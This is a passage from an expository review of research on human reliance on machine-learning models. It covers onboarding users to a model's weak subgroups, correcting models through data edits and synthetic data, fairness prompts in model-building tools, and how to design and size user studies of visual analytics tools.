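Without a warning on each case, users have to remember which groups the system fails on and recognize cases from them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to train users for this in advance. Their method, IntegrAI, uses records of how well people do without the AI system and when they choose to use its answer. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people would gain most by using the system more or by ignoring it. These may not be the groups where the system errs most, because the gain also depends on the user's accuracy.

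A language model describes each group from 15 cases inside it and five outside. IntegrAI then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In the researchers' example, the first description of a group of photos mentioned highways at night. A photo of a busy city street at night was a counterexample, and the final description specified uncongested highways.

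Participants judged whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. In each lesson, they judged a photo and learned whether they and the system were right. They then saw a description of the photo's group, advice on whether to use the system for that group, and more examples. In the test that followed, some participants saw this advice beside each photo, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them. Other participants practised on examples from Domino's clusters without descriptions. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 photos each.

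| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with predictions | 77.2% |
| Person with predictions and advice beside each photo | 81.4% |
| Person with predictions, after practice on Domino's clusters | 80.4% |
| Person with predictions, after IntegrAI's lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with predictions and advice, after IntegrAI's lessons | 79.9% |

Only IntegrAI's lessons without the added advice improved significantly on predictions alone, by 5.4 points. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain came from the content of the lessons and not just from practice. But the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.8 points, so the lessons' leads of 2.2 points over practice on Domino's clusters and 1.2 points over advice beside each photo could easily be due to chance.

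Everyone in the study, including those without lessons, had first seen a card listing the system's accuracy overall and for several subgroups, so the lessons added something the card had not provided. The card listed an accuracy of 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photos with none. These figures were correct, but users could hardly use them, because someone deciding whether a photo contains a traffic light can't know which figure applies without already knowing the answer.

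The lessons did not raise scores in a second task, which used multiple-choice exam questions with answers and short explanations from the language model GPT-3.5. People scored 52.8% alone and GPT-3.5 scored 72.9%. Together they scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. With only the advice beside each question they scored 69.8%, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When people trail a model by 20 points, they should override it on few kinds of question. Mozannar and colleagues add that some of GPT-3.5's explanations expressed uncertainty, which could warn people without any lesson.

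### Newer tests with language models

A user may learn that a language model is bad at a subject and still have no better answer to give. Stringham and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that the exam-question study had used the wrong measure. They took its questions and failure descriptions, added some questions that no description covered, and asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, and participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions again.

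The lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures in some subjects:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The 20 questions were spread over 15 categories, so most of these figures rest on one or two questions. Still, the recognition problem could explain the falls, since participants seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Stringham and colleagues also don't say how to help people who correctly decide not to use the model but can't answer the question themselves. That situation is more common now, because current models answer such exam questions far better than GPT-3.5 did.

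Users can also look for clues in the answer itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Users can use these clues even if no one has already described the groups on which the model fails, but the clues help only if they appear in wrong answers.

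Reliance is also harder to measure with language models than with yes-or-no predictions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to the models' conversational style, complex answers and wide range of uses. Someone who keeps half of an answer and checks the rest has neither followed the model nor overridden it.

### Deciding whether to use a model at all

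Before anyone relies on individual predictions, someone has to decide whether to adopt the model. Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six subject-matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company for *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022). The data scientists brought up performance metrics a median of 11 times, and the experts a median of 3.5 times. The experts wanted to know when a model might fail and whether it was better than their current methods. One expert said that people in the audience are often too embarrassed to admit they don't understand.

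The researchers drew up nine guidelines for presenting a model. Presenters should annotate their charts, compare the model with current practice and a simple baseline, and show visually what summary metrics mean. They should explain the largest errors, describe the data and be open about the model's weaknesses. They should also start slowly, define terms in a document people can read beforehand, and work through realistic examples. The comparison with current practice matters most for deciding whether to rely on the model, because experts can't tell from an error rate alone whether they would do better without it.

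About six months later, four of the experts saw two presentations, each proposing to replace an existing model with a new one. The first, on predicting cars' fuel economy, gave a table of metrics. The second, on predicting house prices, followed the guidelines. The experts rated the parts of the second presentation for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. All four gave the top score to a heatmap of errors across subgroups, and examples of the new model's weaknesses averaged 6.75. A bar chart of every case's error, sorted by size, averaged only 2.75 because the old and new models' charts looked alike.

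Ratings from four people are weak evidence. Everyone also saw the plainer presentation first, and the two presentations used different datasets. The new model was better both times, so an expert could have chosen correctly without understanding where it performed poorly.

In *VMS*, He, Raj and colleagues (2024) checked people's choices against further data. Sixteen people from the medical field, mostly early in their careers, used the VMS tool to compare four models that predict how long patients will stay in intensive care. The tool showed each model's predictions and errors, and how important measurements such as blood pressure were to its predictions at each hour. The researchers hid the chart of overall performance so that participants would draw on their medical knowledge.

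In one task, each participant chose a patient for whom models M2 and M3 had made similar errors, and judged which model's use of the measurements made more sense. Twelve of the 16 preferred M3. M2 had the smaller percentage error on the 40 patients in the tool, so anyone who relied on the hidden performance chart would have chosen M2. But on 1,475 patients, M2's error was about twice as large as M3's, so most participants had chosen the better model.

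However, all 16 participants compared the same two models, so their agreement doesn't show that the approach would work for another pair. Participants often favoured models that seemed to use more varied or relevant measurements, but such models aren't necessarily more accurate. Their reasons also conflicted. Two people saw giving weight to the same measurement at several different hours as a strength in a model, and two others saw it as a weakness.

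The participants' other choices were less clear. They ranked all four models for heart patients aged 66 to 70, though the tool had data on only five of them. On 126 such patients, M4 had the smallest error, followed by M3, M1 and M2. Participants ranked M1 last and M2 second to last, but no two models' rankings differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

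## Using what the tool shows to correct the model

Someone who maintains a model can override its predictions for a subgroup where it performs poorly, but they can also change the training data, the variables, the model itself or the rules for its use. Once they have tested the failure hypothesis on fresh cases, the right choice depends on the cause, which may be wrong labels, too few examples, a missing variable or outcomes that nobody could predict.

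### Matching the correction to the cause

Repairing the data makes sense when the records are wrong. A blood pressure of zero in a living patient, for example, is almost certainly a missing measurement, and a model that treats it as a real reading can learn a false pattern. The developer can look up the true value, mark the zero as missing, or delete the record. Deleting is easiest, but it removes patients with missing measurements from the training data, and a clinic will keep seeing such patients.

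Collecting more data helps when the model was trained on too few examples from a group. A developer can check this without collecting any by retraining the model with half of the group's examples removed. If the error rate on the group hardly changes, doubling the number of examples probably won't help much either.

More examples also won't help if the model treats two kinds of case alike because no variable separates them. The developer then needs to add one that does. Removing a variable can help when its values are unreliable or won't be available at the time of the prediction.

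Training normally counts every mistake equally, so a large group influences the model more than a small one. A developer can give a subgroup more weight, so that mistakes on its members count for more, or train a separate model for it. A separate model suits a subgroup whose patterns differ from everyone else's, but the subgroup should be large because the new model learns from fewer cases.

Gotz and Sun (2014), in *Visualizing Accuracy to Improve Predictive Model Performance*, built an early prototype for this. In their example, a model predicts which heart patients will need a valve replacement. The user splits the patients into three groups by the lab tests they have had, and the tool colours each group by the model's accuracy. The user can then select the worst group and start training a new model on it. To help users find such groups, the tool plots each event in the patients' records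 by two numbers:

*p* = share of correctly predicted patients who had the event

*n* = share of wrongly predicted patients who had the event

The second number is the coverage of the group that had the event. If the model is wrong about a share *e* of all patients, its error rate in that group is

*n* × *e* / (*n* × *e* + *p* × (1 − *e*))

One potassium drug code had a *p* of about 50% and an *n* of about 20%. If the model's overall error rate were 20%, it would be wrong about 9% of the patients with that code. Gotz and Sun describe how the tool works but don't report whether the separate models were more accurate.

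If nobody can find a better variable or more data, the remaining option is to stop using the model for that group. In the Census Income example, withdrawing the model from married people with no capital gains or losses would leave an error rate of about 3% for everyone else, but 38% of people would no longer get a prediction. Someone would have to judge those cases another way, possibly less accurately.

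A newer kind of correction changes the model's internal components instead of its data. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who tried this. The tool they used ranks the components that contributed most to a prediction, and the user changes how active a component is and sees how the prediction changes. This can test an explanation directly. If a bird classifier relies on cactuses, suppressing the component that responds to cactuses should change its prediction. The practitioners explored the model first without these controls and then with them, so the researchers can't attribute changes in their reasoning to the controls alone. A component may also matter for other kinds of image, so suppressing it to help one group could harm another.

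### Moving errors from one group to another

Corrections to the data can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose a model screens 800 patients under 60 and 200 older patients for diabetes. It flags everyone whose blood glucose is above a single cut-off of 140. Between 120 and 140 there are 100 younger patients, 20 of whom have diabetes, and 50 older patients, 40 of whom have it. Outside this range, the model is wrong about 40 younger and 10 older patients whether the cut-off is 120 or 140.

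| Cut-off | Error rate, under 60 | Error rate, 60 and over | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 for everyone | 7.5% | 25% | 11% |
| 120 for everyone | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| 140 under 60, 120 from 60 | 7.5% | 10% | 8% |

A subgroup tool would show the 25% error rate for older patients, and a developer might respond by giving those patients more weight in training. If each older patient counts *w* times, the weighted mistakes between 120 and 140 total 20 + 40*w* with the higher cut-off and 80 + 10*w* with the lower one. Training switches to the lower cut-off once *w* exceeds 2. The error rate for older patients then falls to 10%, but the rate for younger patients doubles and the model makes more mistakes overall.

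The clinic might still accept this, because the lower cut-off finds 60 more people with diabetes, though it also raises 90 more false alarms. But the underlying problem is that the model doesn't use age. Adding age as a variable, or training a separate model for older patients, would allow two cut-offs and reduce the errors without harming the younger group.

To check for such harm, the developer can run the old and new models on the same test cases and count the predictions that changed. Lowering the cut-off for everyone has this effect:

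| | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 and over | 40 | 10 |

A rough test for chance is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. A result above 2 is unlikely to be luck. Here it is 6 for the younger patients and about 4 for the older ones. In a small group with six predictions newly right and three newly wrong, it would be 1. The developer should run this test on every group that matters, including those the model did well on before, because a list of the worst groups would leave out the younger patients here. With many groups, a few will seem to get worse by chance, so any harm should be confirmed on new cases.

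### EXMOS: correcting a diabetes model from a dashboard

The *EXMOS* study (2024) tested whether healthcare workers could improve a model by changing its training data. The model, a random forest, predicted diabetes from eight variables, such as blood glucose, age and body mass index, in the records of 768 Pima Indian women. The researchers chose this dataset for its faults, including many zero values, some extreme values and unequal numbers of patients with and without diabetes. The model classified about 80% of the test patients correctly.

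Participants saw one of three dashboards. The data-centric dashboard showed each variable's distribution, the main oddities in the data and an overall score for data quality. The model-centric dashboard listed the most important variables according to SHAP and simple rules that approximated the model's decisions. The third dashboard combined the two. All three displayed the model's overall accuracy, but none broke its errors down by subgroup.

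Participants could change the data by hand, either by removing a variable or by limiting its values to a range, which excluded patients outside it. Or they could select a problem from a list, such as extreme values or closely correlated variables, and let the software correct it. The software then retrained the model and updated the dashboard. Participants had 15 minutes and unlimited attempts to raise the accuracy as far as they could, and had to finish on their best version.

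| | Data-centric | Model-centric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Raised the model's accuracy, as reported | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual attempts that beat the original accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automated attempts that beat it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The percentages in the second row don't fit the group sizes above them. No whole number of people is 59.25% of 25 or 40% of 27. The percentages do fit 16 of 27 and 10 of 25, but that reverses the group sizes in the participant table. The study's other test results fit the sizes in the table and put the data-centric group ahead of the model-centric one. The researchers may have divided the right counts by the wrong totals. The correct shares would then be 64% (16 of 25) and 37% (10 of 27), and the order of the dashboards would stay the same.

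People with both displays reached significantly higher accuracy than those with only the model-centric one. Their lead over the data-centric group is less certain. The published p-value is 0.004, but the published test statistic, with groups of 25 and 18, gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would not be significant at the 0.0167 threshold the researchers set for three comparisons.

Dropouts may also have affected the result. The researchers recruited 92 people, assigned them to dashboards at random and excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or the questions. If each dashboard started with about 31 people, the combined one lost about 13 and the others lost four to six each. The people who gave up on the combined dashboard may have been those who found it overwhelming. In the worst case, if none of the excluded people would have raised the accuracy, the share who raised it with the combined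 dashboard would be 16 of 31, or 52%, about the same as with the data-centric one.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the dashboards helped compared with just having the controls. Luck alone could account for many of the successes. Suppose a pointless change to the training data has a 40% chance of raising the score on a fixed set of test patients. After three such changes, treated as independent, the chance that at least one has raised the score is

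1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Participants kept their best version, so a large share of successes doesn't by itself show skill. The share of individual attempts that worked is better evidence because it also counts the failed attempts. That share was highest with both displays, at 75% for manual changes.

### Understanding, trust and workload in EXMOS

The three groups did not differ significantly in understanding or trust. The questions testing understanding included what an accuracy of 82% means, how many variables the model used and which variable had a symmetrical distribution. They measured how well people read the dashboard, not whether they knew which patients the model got wrong. With 18 to 27 people per group, the study may also have been too small to detect moderate differences.

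Participants with both displays reported a significantly higher workload, but the researchers conclude that this did not harm understanding or trust. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, an earlier summary by Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), described the combined dashboard as the most effective for building trust and improving understanding. The test results don't support that, although in interviews some participants linked the displays to greater trust.

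Those 35-minute (approximately) interviews were with 30 other healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard. Sixteen of the 30 thought the model-centric displays were insufficient on their own or hard to act on. One said that nurses already know glucose matters most for diabetes, and another wanted to know which risks to target, not which variables the model used. Fourteen said the data displays helped them understand what had changed after they edited the data. Twelve found the automated corrections easier and faster than manual ones but harder to understand.

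After removing the extreme values from the data, one participant said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values". Their trust came from how the data looked after the edit. The model might have become no better at predicting diabetes in patients with unusual measurements, who would still come to the clinic.

Other participants were more wary. Six of the ten who saw only the model-centric dashboard feared that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. Some participants suggested that nurses decide on changes as a group, or that a panel approve them first. The researchers recommend such a panel, along with a history of changes that users can undo and a warning when an edit removes many patients.

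### A higher score from an easier test

Filtering can raise a model's accuracy without improving the model. A fifth of the 768 patients, a common share to set aside for testing, is 154. If the model is right about 123 of them, its accuracy is 80%. Suppose a user then excludes patients with extreme values, and the software applies the same limits to the test data. If this removes 20 test patients, and the model was wrong about half of them, the new accuracy is

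(123 − 10) / (154 − 20) = 113 / 134 ≈ 84%

The dashboard would show a gain of four points even if every prediction stayed the same, because the user has stopped counting some of the patients for whom the model is least accurate.

It is unclear whether this happened in *EXMOS*. The paper describes the filters as changes to the training data and the accuracy on the dashboard as test accuracy, but it doesn't say whether the test patients stayed the same after filtering. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes the software more fully but doesn't settle the question either. If the software didn't filter the test data, the gains were real improvements on those patients, apart from any luck in picking the best attempt. If it did, some of the gains may be like the one in the example.

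Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group even when the test set is unfiltered. *EXMOS* gives excluding patients over 80 from the training data as an example of a manual change. Suppose these patients make up 2% of the test set and the model's error rate on them rises from 20% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, so a gain of half a point among everyone else would more than offset the drop. If these patients were also filtered out of the test set, the harm wouldn't show up at all. A user who excludes them from training should either check the model's errors on them or stop using the model for them.

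Comparing both versions on the same complete set of patients solves the filtering problem. It doesn't remove the luck involved in trying many changes and keeping the best, so the final version also needs a test on patients whose results weren't used to choose it.

### Manual control or automatic correction

All participants in the first study could use both manual and automated changes. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared the two by giving each of 74 healthcare workers only one of them. Everyone in this study saw the combined dashboard and had ten minutes to improve a diabetes model.

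In the manual group, 84% of participants raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. Manual attempts succeeded 71% of the time and automated ones 51%. The manual group clicked more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model. Trust stayed about the same in both groups.

Scores on the test of understanding rose significantly in the manual group but not in the automated one. The difference between the two groups' gains was far from significant (p = .68), so these results don't show that manual control teaches people more.

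The manual group may have done better because its members used their medical knowledge, or because sliders offer many more possible changes than a short list of corrections, and so more chances to find one that happens to suit the test patients. A third group making random manual changes could have distinguished between these explanations. The researchers warn that direct control over the data can introduce biases or fit the model too closely to particular data. They recommend combining manual and automated changes, with supervision by both medical and AI experts. As in the earlier study, they don't say whether the filters also applied to the test patients.

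### Synthetic patients for groups with little data

Filters only remove data, but a small group usually needs more. When collecting real cases isn't practical, software can generate synthetic ones that resemble them. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthcare workers to guide this process for another diabetes model. The model's data covered 4,303 patients and 17 variables, and its initial accuracy was 93%.

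The tool showed the model's accuracy for each segment of a variable, along with the segment's representation rate and coverage, which measure how well the data represented it. The representation rate is the size of a segment divided by the size of the largest one. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild illness, 150 with a moderate one and 250 with a severe one, the rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. Coverage here means whether a segment has a minimum number of cases, not the share of errors that a subgroup contains. If the minimum were 200, only the moderate group would fall short.

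Participants chose which segments needed more patients, generated them, and corrected or deleted implausible ones before retraining the model. The software can create patients who could not exist, such as an obese person with a body mass index below 18. One participant reported fixing records that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure.

Of the 35 participants, 24 raised the model's accuracy, on average to about 95%, and the others left it unchanged. An automated search that tried to balance the groups without medical knowledge reached 93.8%. Participants who improved the model made more of their edits to diagnostic measurements, such as blood glucose, than those who didn't. This suggests that medical knowledge helped, although participants could also retrain the model several times and see its accuracy each time.

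Synthetic patients were least reliable when participants generated many from a few real ones. In those cases, the original model was much less accurate on the generated patients, and the researchers found many abnormal records among them. Some participants generated more than 50,000 patients. Generating data is therefore riskiest for the smallest groups, which most need more data.

Thirty-one participants made the groups more evenly represented, by about 4% on the first measure and 6% on the second. But a more even dataset does not guarantee fewer errors for the groups that were small. If the synthetic patients don't resemble real ones closely enough, the model may learn the wrong pattern for those groups. An increase in overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because small groups contribute little to it. The researchers recommend a final test on separate, untouched data. To show that the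 correction worked, that test would have to compare error rates for real patients in each group before and after the correction.

Participants' trust in the system rose by about 7% after the task. The researchers suggest this may be because they had reduced the imbalance, and participants who achieved more even representation did tend to trust the system more. But trust might also have risen because participants had spent half an hour working on the model and watching its scores go up.

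### Prompts to consider fairness

Tools that let people build models without programming can also intervene before a faulty model is finished. *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026) tested two small additions to such a tool. Participants had ten minutes to build the best model they could for predicting loan approvals from 10,000 American mortgage records. They chose the variables and one of three model types.

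The researchers recruited 48 people and analysed 34, after excluding those who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions. Of these, 17 saw only measures of performance. The other 17 also saw a warning that they could introduce bias whenever they selected race, gender or ethnicity as a variable, but they could ignore it. After training, they saw a chart of the model's true positive rate (the share of actual approvals that it predicted correctly) for each demographic group.

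| | Performance only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive variables used, out of three | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The first two differences were significant, but the last two were not. The equal opportunity gap is the largest difference in true positive rate between any two racial groups, two genders or two ethnicities. A gap of 0.142 means the model recognised approvals about 14 percentage points more often in one group than in another.

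A smaller gap doesn't mean that the model served anyone better, as in the atrial fibrillation example, where a higher threshold narrowed the gap between men and women. A model that approved everyone would have no gap. Li and Toxtli-Hernández don't report the underlying rates or the models' accuracy in each condition, so it is unclear whether the gap shrank because the worst-served group gained or because the others lost.

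The measure also treats the lenders' past decisions as correct. If lenders wrongly refused qualified applicants from one group, a model that copied those refusals could still have a small gap, because only past approvals count towards the true positive rate.

Participants saw the warning and the chart together, so the study can't show which one changed their choices. The warning is the more likely reason they used fewer sensitive variables, since it appeared as they selected them and several participants mentioned its influence. But it discourages the use of every sensitive variable, whether or not the variable causes harm. In the glucose example, including age let the model serve older patients without harming younger ones, and a similar warning might have led the developer to leave age out. The chart is closer to what subgroup tools provide, because it shows whether adding or removing a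 variable changes the results for each group.

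## Testing whether a tool helps its users

Most papers that present a visual tool don't test whether it improves analysis. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on visual-analytics systems, which combine interactive charts with automated analysis. The papers came from three major visualization conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies, about 32% used interviews, and fewer than 7% included an experiment. In a preliminary look at later papers, Zhang found a similar pattern.

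Experiments are also uncommon in research on explaining models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Only 22% included a user study of any kind, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* cites the 22% as the share of explainability tools with a user study that measures comprehension, but that share is probably lower, because the review counted user studies whatever they measured.

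Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. But they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed studies whose abstracts used other words. Of the 253 papers they checked, 237 were relevant, and 54% of those reported a human study.

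### Why case studies and praise can't show cause

In a case study, someone analyses data with the tool and the researchers describe what that person found. Suppose seven out of ten experts find a serious failure with the tool. If seven out of ten would also have found it with a plain table of errors, the tool added nothing, but the published case study would be the same.

Researchers also choose which cases to publish. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) reviewed 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning and found that all relied on case-study evidence, usually one to three examples. The papers seldom reported how long the researchers had searched for an example that worked. One good example proves that a tool can be useful, but not that people do better on average with it than without it.

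Praise from experts has the same weakness, because an expert who has used only the new tool must guess how the analysis would have gone without it. In several of the 52 papers, the experts who judged the tool had also advised on its design, which gave them a reason to like it.

Case studies and interviews can still show why a display confuses people, as the think-aloud study of Divisi did for its map. To show that a tool improves analysis, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, or compare the same people with and without it.

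### The users

Participants should be people who would do the job in practice. Suh and colleagues found many papers that tested tools on college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists. Other papers relied on two or three experts or didn't disclose how the participants knew the authors. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, only about 16 had user studies with domain experts, which is 23% of those with user studies.

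Studies of reliance have the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Novices are suitable for testing a chart meant for the public, but when they test a tool for nurses, they lack the medical knowledge needed to spot suspicious values in the data.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) shows how a small expert study can go wrong. The tool helps developers diagnose language-model systems that look up documents before answering. Four experts evaluated it, but two of them had already taken part in the study that shaped its design. Excluding those two would have removed the conflict of interest but halved the sample. It would be better to recruit separate people for the evaluation before the design work begins.

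### The task

To test whether a tool helps its users, researchers need to give participants a task they could fail. In the RAGExplorer study, experts watched a live demonstration and then used the tool for 30 minutes. The researchers guided them through the paper's two case studies, though the experts could also explore freely. This can show that experts can follow the steps to a known finding, but not that they would have worked out those steps themselves.

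Zhang points out that fully open tasks can make results hard to compare, because one person might compare models one by one while another compares variables. Forcing everyone to use one method might leave some people unable to finish. Zhang suggests testing the main parts of a system separately.

*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) tests diagnostic messages for people who build generative-AI workflows, and it breaks the participants' task into steps that researchers can score. For each workflow, participants said whether it was faulty, located the fault, and chose a type of repair and then a specific one. A subgroup study could similarly ask participants whether the model performs poorly on any subgroup, which subgroup it is, what causes the errors and what to do about them.

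A task can also be too easy. In *From Attribution to Action*, every participant corrected both of the model's faults. When everyone succeeds, researchers can't use the score to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. They could find this out by piloting the task with a few people, while there is still time to make it harder.

### The comparison tool

The fairest test compares the tool with whatever the participants would otherwise use. For data scientists, this might be a notebook with the same data and predictions, a table of error rates for each variable and a simple decision tree. Both groups need the same training and time. Suh and colleagues describe papers that instead asked people to choose between the new explanation and a plainly worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

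Some studies compare versions of a tool but have no group that works without it. *EXMOS*, for example, had no group without explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chatbot that answers questions about a model with a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone also saw the same charts of how the model works, but no group had only the charts, so the study can't show whether either kind of help was better than the charts alone. The researchers plan to add a group without help to their full study.

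When each participant tries both tools, the order can affect the results. In *From Attribution to Action*, all participants did the two tasks in the same order, and they needed fewer attempts to complete the second. They may have learned from the first task, or the second may have been easier. Half the participants should therefore start with one tool and half with the other. Each participant also needs a different dataset for each tool, because someone who has already found a failure can't search for it afresh. In the ComfyUI study, each workflow appeared with the diagnostics for five participants and without them for the other five, so a difference in difficulty between workflows could not favour either version.

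### A known right answer

If researchers don't know the right answer, they can count what people found but not how much of it was true. One solution is to plant failures. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people reviewed a data analysis containing eight planted defects. Fourteen noticed that the analysis had left out people who never adopted the product, and 12 noticed that it measured adoption in only one way. The grader counted a defect as caught only if they could point to words the participant had written, so a vague remark such as "the data may be biased" didn't count. One of the authors did the grading, though, and a comparison of tools would be safer with a grader who doesn't know which tool each participant used.

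A test that plants failures also needs cases without them, to expose participants who report failures everywhere. Of the 12 workflows in the ComfyUI study, eight were faulty and four were valid. Someone who called everything faulty would catch all eight faults and be right 67% of the time, but would also raise four false alarms. In a subgroup study, the equivalent of a valid workflow is a group that looks bad in the data participants see but has no real performance gap.

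Researchers who plant failures may choose the kind their tool finds best, as in Pastor and colleagues' test of DivExplorer. Kruschel and colleagues avoided choosing specific failures by training a model of bicycle rentals on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to about 130. They defined the right answers as the regions where this model differed most from one trained on all the data. But the second model can also be wrong, so a region where both models make the same mistake would not count as a weakness.

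The other solution is to let participants look for natural failures and then test their written claims on fresh data, as Johnson and colleagues did with photographs. This method doesn't favour a chosen kind of failure, but it can't reveal failures that every participant missed. A study that uses both methods can measure both false claims and missed failures.

### The outcome

Many evaluations measure users' opinions. In the study in *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing language models' errors, 12 people filled in a questionnaire on whether the tool helped them understand errors and saved them time. Some of the papers Suh and colleagues reviewed just asked people whether they thought something was explainable. Such answers are a poor substitute for a test. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model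 and how well they did was 0.33, so one explains only about 11% of the variation in the other.

A tool that improves one outcome may not improve another. Kruschel and colleagues, who measured three outcomes separately, found that their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 against 121. But the participants correctly answered only about 33% of the questions about where the model was badly wrong, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. They may have beaten the model partly by using common sense about when people cycle. In *From Attribution to Action*, one participant corrected a fault by trial and error without identifying the problem or the component responsible.

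To measure reliance, researchers should record each person's own answer before showing the model's, because people can agree with a model without relying on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use these first answers to distinguish following the model too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases.

The earlier 100-case example shows the difference. The model is right in 80 cases, the user alone in 70, and a user who overrides the model throughout its weak subgroup in 86. If the answers are yes or no and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the two disagree in about 38 cases, 15 of them in the weak subgroup. The user who overrides the model in that subgroup follows it in the other 23. A second user who follows the model equally often, but in 23 disagreements picked at random, gets only about 76 cases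 right, fewer than the 80 they would get by always following it.

Guo and colleagues measure success on a scale that starts at the score of the model alone or the person alone, whichever is higher, and ends at the best attainable score. In this example, the scale runs from 80 to 86, so a group that averaged 83 with a tool would have made half of the possible gain. Reporting only that the group beat unaided users, who averaged 70, by 13 points would hide that 10 of those points came from having the model.

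Researchers who claim that a tool leads to better models have to measure those models' performance. Only 19 of the 52 papers covered in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* described or measured the effect of a change that someone made after using the tool.

### The sample size

*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. A study of that size may reveal confusing buttons, but it is rarely large enough to compare tools.

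Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference they are looking for is real. To compare two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly this many independent answers per condition:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In Johnson and colleagues' study, 35% of hypotheses were correct with random errors and 49% with PlaneSpot. To detect a true difference of that size, a study would need

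7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2499) / 0.14² ≈ 191

hypotheses per condition. The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

| True shares correct | Hypotheses needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 35% and 42% | 755 |
| 35% and 49% | 191 |
| 35% and 63% | 46 |
| 35% and 73% | 23 |

With about 45 observations per condition, the study was easily large enough to detect Domino's lead of 38 points, but it had only about a 27% chance of detecting a true lead of 14 points. The 95% interval for PlaneSpot's lead runs from about −6 to +34 points, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about whether PlaneSpot helps.

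Even 191 is too low if the answers aren't independent. When *m* answers come from the same source and have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number increases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If each person used one tool and wrote four hypotheses with a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1.3, so the study would need about 250 hypotheses per tool, from 62 people. Having each person use both tools lowers this number, because differences between people partly cancel out.

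Johnson and colleagues' participants saw groups from every source, but three people described each group, and a misleading group could mislead all three. The published standard errors match those for fully independent hypotheses, so they may be too small. If the correlation between hypotheses about the same group were 0.5, the number of hypotheses needed would double to about 380 per condition.

Some recent papers handle these issues better. *Explanation Navigator* calculated in advance that it needed 318 people and recruited 320. Its analysis also accounted for differences in participants' ability and in question difficulty. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, counts each participant once in its power calculation, however many choices that person made.

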